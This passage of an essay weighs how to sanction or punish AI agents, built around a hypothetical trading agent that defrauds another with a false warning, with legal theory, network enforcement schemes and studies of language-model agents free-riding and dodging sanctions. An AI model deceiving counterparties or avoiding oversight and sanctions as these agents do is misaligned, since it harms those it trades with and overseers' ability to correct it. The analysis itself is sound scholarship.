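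It can also restrict A without excluding it, for example by limiting A to small trades, delaying its messages by ten minutes so that a monitor can check them, or requiring a person to approve any message about another agent's account. A human fraudster might find constant supervision humiliating, but A presumably would not. The restrictions can also be much more precise than a prison sentence, which stops a forger from forging cheques but also from seeing his children.

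### Condemning a robot

The expressive purpose of punishment is to send a public message. In *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965), Feinberg used this purpose to distinguish punishments from mere penalties, such as parking tickets. Both are unpleasant, but punishment also expresses resentment and disapproval. He imagined a military pilot who fires on another country's aircraft over international waters. The pilot's government can disown the attack by punishing him, and people may suspect that it approved if it does nothing.

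A's firm is in a similar position. If it quietly retrains A and keeps the credits, B's firm could reasonably conclude that A's firm regretted only getting caught. Publicly withdrawing A from the exchange would be more convincing evidence of regret. The message is for B's firm and the other traders, so A doesn't need to care about it or understand it.

The legal scholar Ying Hu makes a fuller case for condemning machines in *Robot Criminals* (2019). As Abbott and Sarch summarise her conditions, a robot could be convicted only if it can make nontrivial moral decisions and communicate them to people, and if somebody has allowed it to act without immediate human supervision. She compares the algorithms behind its moral decisions to a company's internal decision-making procedures. If we can say that a company acted for its own reasons when it followed those procedures, she thinks we can say the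 same of the robot. Convicting the robot would censure what it did and might comfort its victims. It wouldn't excuse any person who was also at fault, but sometimes no person is sufficiently at fault to convict.

Abbott and Sarch take these arguments seriously but reject the conclusion. They concentrate on what they call Hard AI Crimes, in which a machine has in effect committed a crime and no identifiable person had a guilty mind. They argue that punishing the machine could express condemnation and deter others, including people who might develop similar systems. They also think it needn't violate the principle that punishment mustn't exceed culpability, because the law can define culpability in its own way, as it already does for companies. Unlike Hu, they don't claim that the machine is morally responsible.

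Abbott and Sarch object to punishing machines because they think the drawbacks would be too great. It would need radical changes to the criminal law and could muddle its concepts. Treating a machine as a criminal might mislead people about what machines are. The punishment could also harm innocent people, such as customers who depend on the machine. And a machine with legal duties might soon acquire legal rights, which Abbott and Sarch call "rights creep". They think that modest changes to the criminal law for people, perhaps together with wider civil liability, would bring most of the same benefits. For example, they suggest designating a "responsible person" for a system, who would be liable for its crimes.

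This argument is about the drawbacks of punishment, and it is convincing as long as there is somebody to designate as responsible. It is weaker for an agent without an owner, and it doesn't consider what we would owe a machine victim. It also concerns only criminal law, so an exchange could still suspend A.

### How agents keep one another in line

Some networks of machines already penalize rule-breakers without deciding whether they deserve it. Mail servers consult shared blocklists and refuse messages from addresses that have sent spam. In the file-sharing system BitTorrent, programs give faster service to those that share files with them, so a program that downloads without sharing has to wait.

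Researchers who design such systems distinguish preventing a breach from detecting and responding to one. Prevention is safer, but it works only for acts that software can recognise in advance. An exchange can stop A from spending credits it doesn't have. It can't as easily stop A from lying, so it has to keep signed records of messages, compare them with what happened and hear complaints. It can then lower A's reputation score, restrict what A may do or exclude it.

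Reputation works only if names are hard to replace. If A can register again for free, it will abandon a bad name as soon as it has one, and other traders will have to distrust all newcomers, including honest ones. A group of copies could also ruin B's reputation by accusing it of frauds it never committed.

Ethereum, the public ledger that the Peraire-Bueno brothers exploited, has a particularly elaborate system of penalties. Validators have to deposit some ether before they can add blocks. If one of them signs two conflicting blocks, the two signatures prove the breach, and anyone who finds them can report them. The network then expels the offender and takes part of its deposit. The deduction grows if many other validators have committed similar breaches at around the same time, so one careless operator loses a little, but a thousand copies attacking together could lose their entire deposits.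 This is a gentler version of collective confiscation, and it doesn't require anyone to work out which validators belong together.

The brothers' validator was almost certain to pay a penalty for its part in their trick, but it was far too small a penalty to deter anyone.

Where no central system enforces the rules, the agents have to do it themselves, usually at some loss to themselves. The political scientist Robert Axelrod simulated this problem in 1986. Each of his twenty players had a level of boldness, which determined how readily they cheated, and a level of vengefulness, which determined how often they punished cheats. A player who cheated gained 3 points, and everyone else lost 1. Any player who saw the cheating could punish it, which took 9 points from the cheat and 2 from the punisher. The more successful players left more descendants, with occasional mutations.

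At first, vengeful players made cheating less rewarding, so boldness fell. But players who never punished anyone benefited equally from the drop in cheating, without the losses that came from punishing others, so vengefulness fell too, and cheating could then return. After a hundred generations, only one of the five runs had even partly established a norm against cheating, and in two runs boldness was high and vengefulness had almost disappeared.

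Axelrod then let players punish anyone who saw someone cheat and did nothing, with the same losses to punisher and punished as before. All five runs now ended with high vengefulness and little cheating, because players who let a cheat off risked being punished themselves. But when José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo rebuilt the simulation in 2005, they could get the opposite outcome by running it for longer or changing the payoffs slightly.

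Designers can decide how readily machine agents punish offences, or pay them to enforce the rules. Ethereum, for example, rewards validators for recording proof of a breach. Such payments remove much of the incentive to leave enforcement to others, but they also encourage agents to look for technical breaches that harmed nobody.

### Rewards instead of punishments

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, tested whether language-model agents would pay to enforce cooperation. Seven agents running on the same model played fifteen rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The software multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally among all seven. An agent got back less than a quarter of each token it contributed, so it did best by keeping its tokens and taking its share of what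 the others put in. But if every agent kept its tokens, they would all end up with less than if they had all contributed.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment took three from the target. The software changed the agents' labels every round, so no agent could build a reputation or pursue a grudge.

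Agents running on Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 people contributed in an earlier experiment, and nearly always chose the sanctioning group. Agents running on o1-mini, one of OpenAI's early "reasoning" models, contributed 5.4 on average and usually chose the group without sanctions. One o1-mini agent's explanation was that it should contribute nothing because the group had no way to enforce cooperation.

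People in the earlier experiment punished more often than they rewarded, in a ratio of about 1.7 to 1. Every model preferred rewards, and GPT-4o's agents hardly punished at all. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence or merely favour positive interactions. But rewards also destroyed no tokens in this game. A reward moves a token from one agent to another, whereas a punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Agents running on o3-mini at its medium setting contributed about 11 tokens each, which should have given them an average of 46.6 tokens a round, but they got only about 41.5. Punishment seems to have destroyed most of what they had gained by cooperating.

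The models date from 2024 and early 2025, most were tested in only five runs, and two had a single run, so these figures don't tell us how current agents would behave. No rule forbade agents from keeping their tokens, so doing so wasn't an offence. The more useful finding is that agents that could avoid sanctions through their choice of group often did. A fraudulent trader could likewise move to an exchange that doesn't punish fraud.

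### People want to punish machines anyway

Ordinary people seem to want machines punished even when they doubt that punishment would work. For *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,315 people in the United States online. Each participant read about a human, robot or AI program that did something harmful in medicine or war, either under human supervision or completely autonomously. They rated from 0 to 3 how responsible the agent was, how much it deserved punishment and how aware it was of what it did.

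Participants gave the machines an average of 1.42 for punishment and the humans 2.41. The machines got only 0.54 for awareness. Those who read about a machine had also answered questions about punishing machines in general, on scales from −2 to 2:

| Question | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Would punishing it achieve retribution? | −0.89 |
| Would punishing it deter it from further offences? | −0.75 |
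| Could it learn from what it did wrong? | +0.55 |
| Should machines be able to hold assets? | −0.96 |
| Should they have physical independence? | −0.55 |

People wanted to punish the machines but opposed giving them any money to pay a fine. A smaller survey of 244 people, chosen to represent the population, gave similar results.

Lima and colleagues suggest that reform may be crucial to people's desire to punish machines, since it was the only purpose they thought punishment could serve. But in the study's own data, participants who had more faith in reform were no keener on punishment (the correlation was −0.02), whereas those who believed more in deterrence were somewhat keener (0.34). People may instead have wanted to warn other machines or their makers, which the survey didn't ask about. Participants also disagreed a great deal, and a significant number wanted no punishment for the machine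 at all.

Participants also thought that the people and companies behind the machine deserved punishment, which should reassure those who worry that blaming machines will protect their makers.

People may act differently from how they answer surveys. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, describe an experiment in which a computer program gave participants an unfair share of some money. Participants were willing to lose part of their own share so that the program would get less, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it. Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the law responds sensibly but victims still feel that nobody has been held to account. Fining the developer may not help, because people can't choose to feel satisfied when somebody else is punished.

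We don't know whether people would regard deleting a program as a punishment, or whether they would want a robot treated differently from a program without a body. It is also unclear when blaming a machine reduces the blame on its makers, and whether people would blame a machine more if its design were more humanlike. These questions have been raised about harm to human victims, but nobody seems to have asked whether people would want one machine punished for what it did to another if no person had lost anything.

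### Punishment or repair?

The exchange can sanction A without punishing it, even if the sanction costs A's firm money. Making A return the credits compensates B's firm. Retraining A fixes a fault. Suspending A until the fault is fixed protects the other traders.

One way to tell repair from punishment is to ask whether the exchange would do the same to an agent that had the same fault but hadn't yet harmed anyone. If an inspection showed that a new agent was likely to send false warnings, retraining it would make as much sense as retraining A. Retraining is repair because it responds to what the agent is likely to do. A fine would make no sense, because the new agent hasn't done anything.

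Suppose A's firm replaced the faulty software an hour after the fraud, and everyone agrees that A will never cheat again. A month's suspension would no longer protect anybody from A. If the exchange still insists on it, it must want to deter others, show its disapproval or give A what it deserves. The suspension is then at least a penalty. To be a punishment of A in Feinberg's sense, it must also condemn A for the fraud, and on Sparrow's view A must suffer from it too. If only A's firm loses by the suspension, the exchange is punishing the firm, even if the order names A.

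Punishing a machine can look the same from outside as replacing it. An engineer who deletes agent A because it is cheaper to replace than to fix runs the same command as an official who deletes it as a sentence for fraud.

Suppose A's firm deletes A and restores it from a backup made the day before the fraud. The restored A has never deceived anybody and has no memory of B. But it has the same weights and instructions as the agent that sent the warning, so it may well send the same warning if given the same opportunity. The exchange has good reason to repair the restored A before letting it trade, but it is hard to say what the restored A should be punished for.
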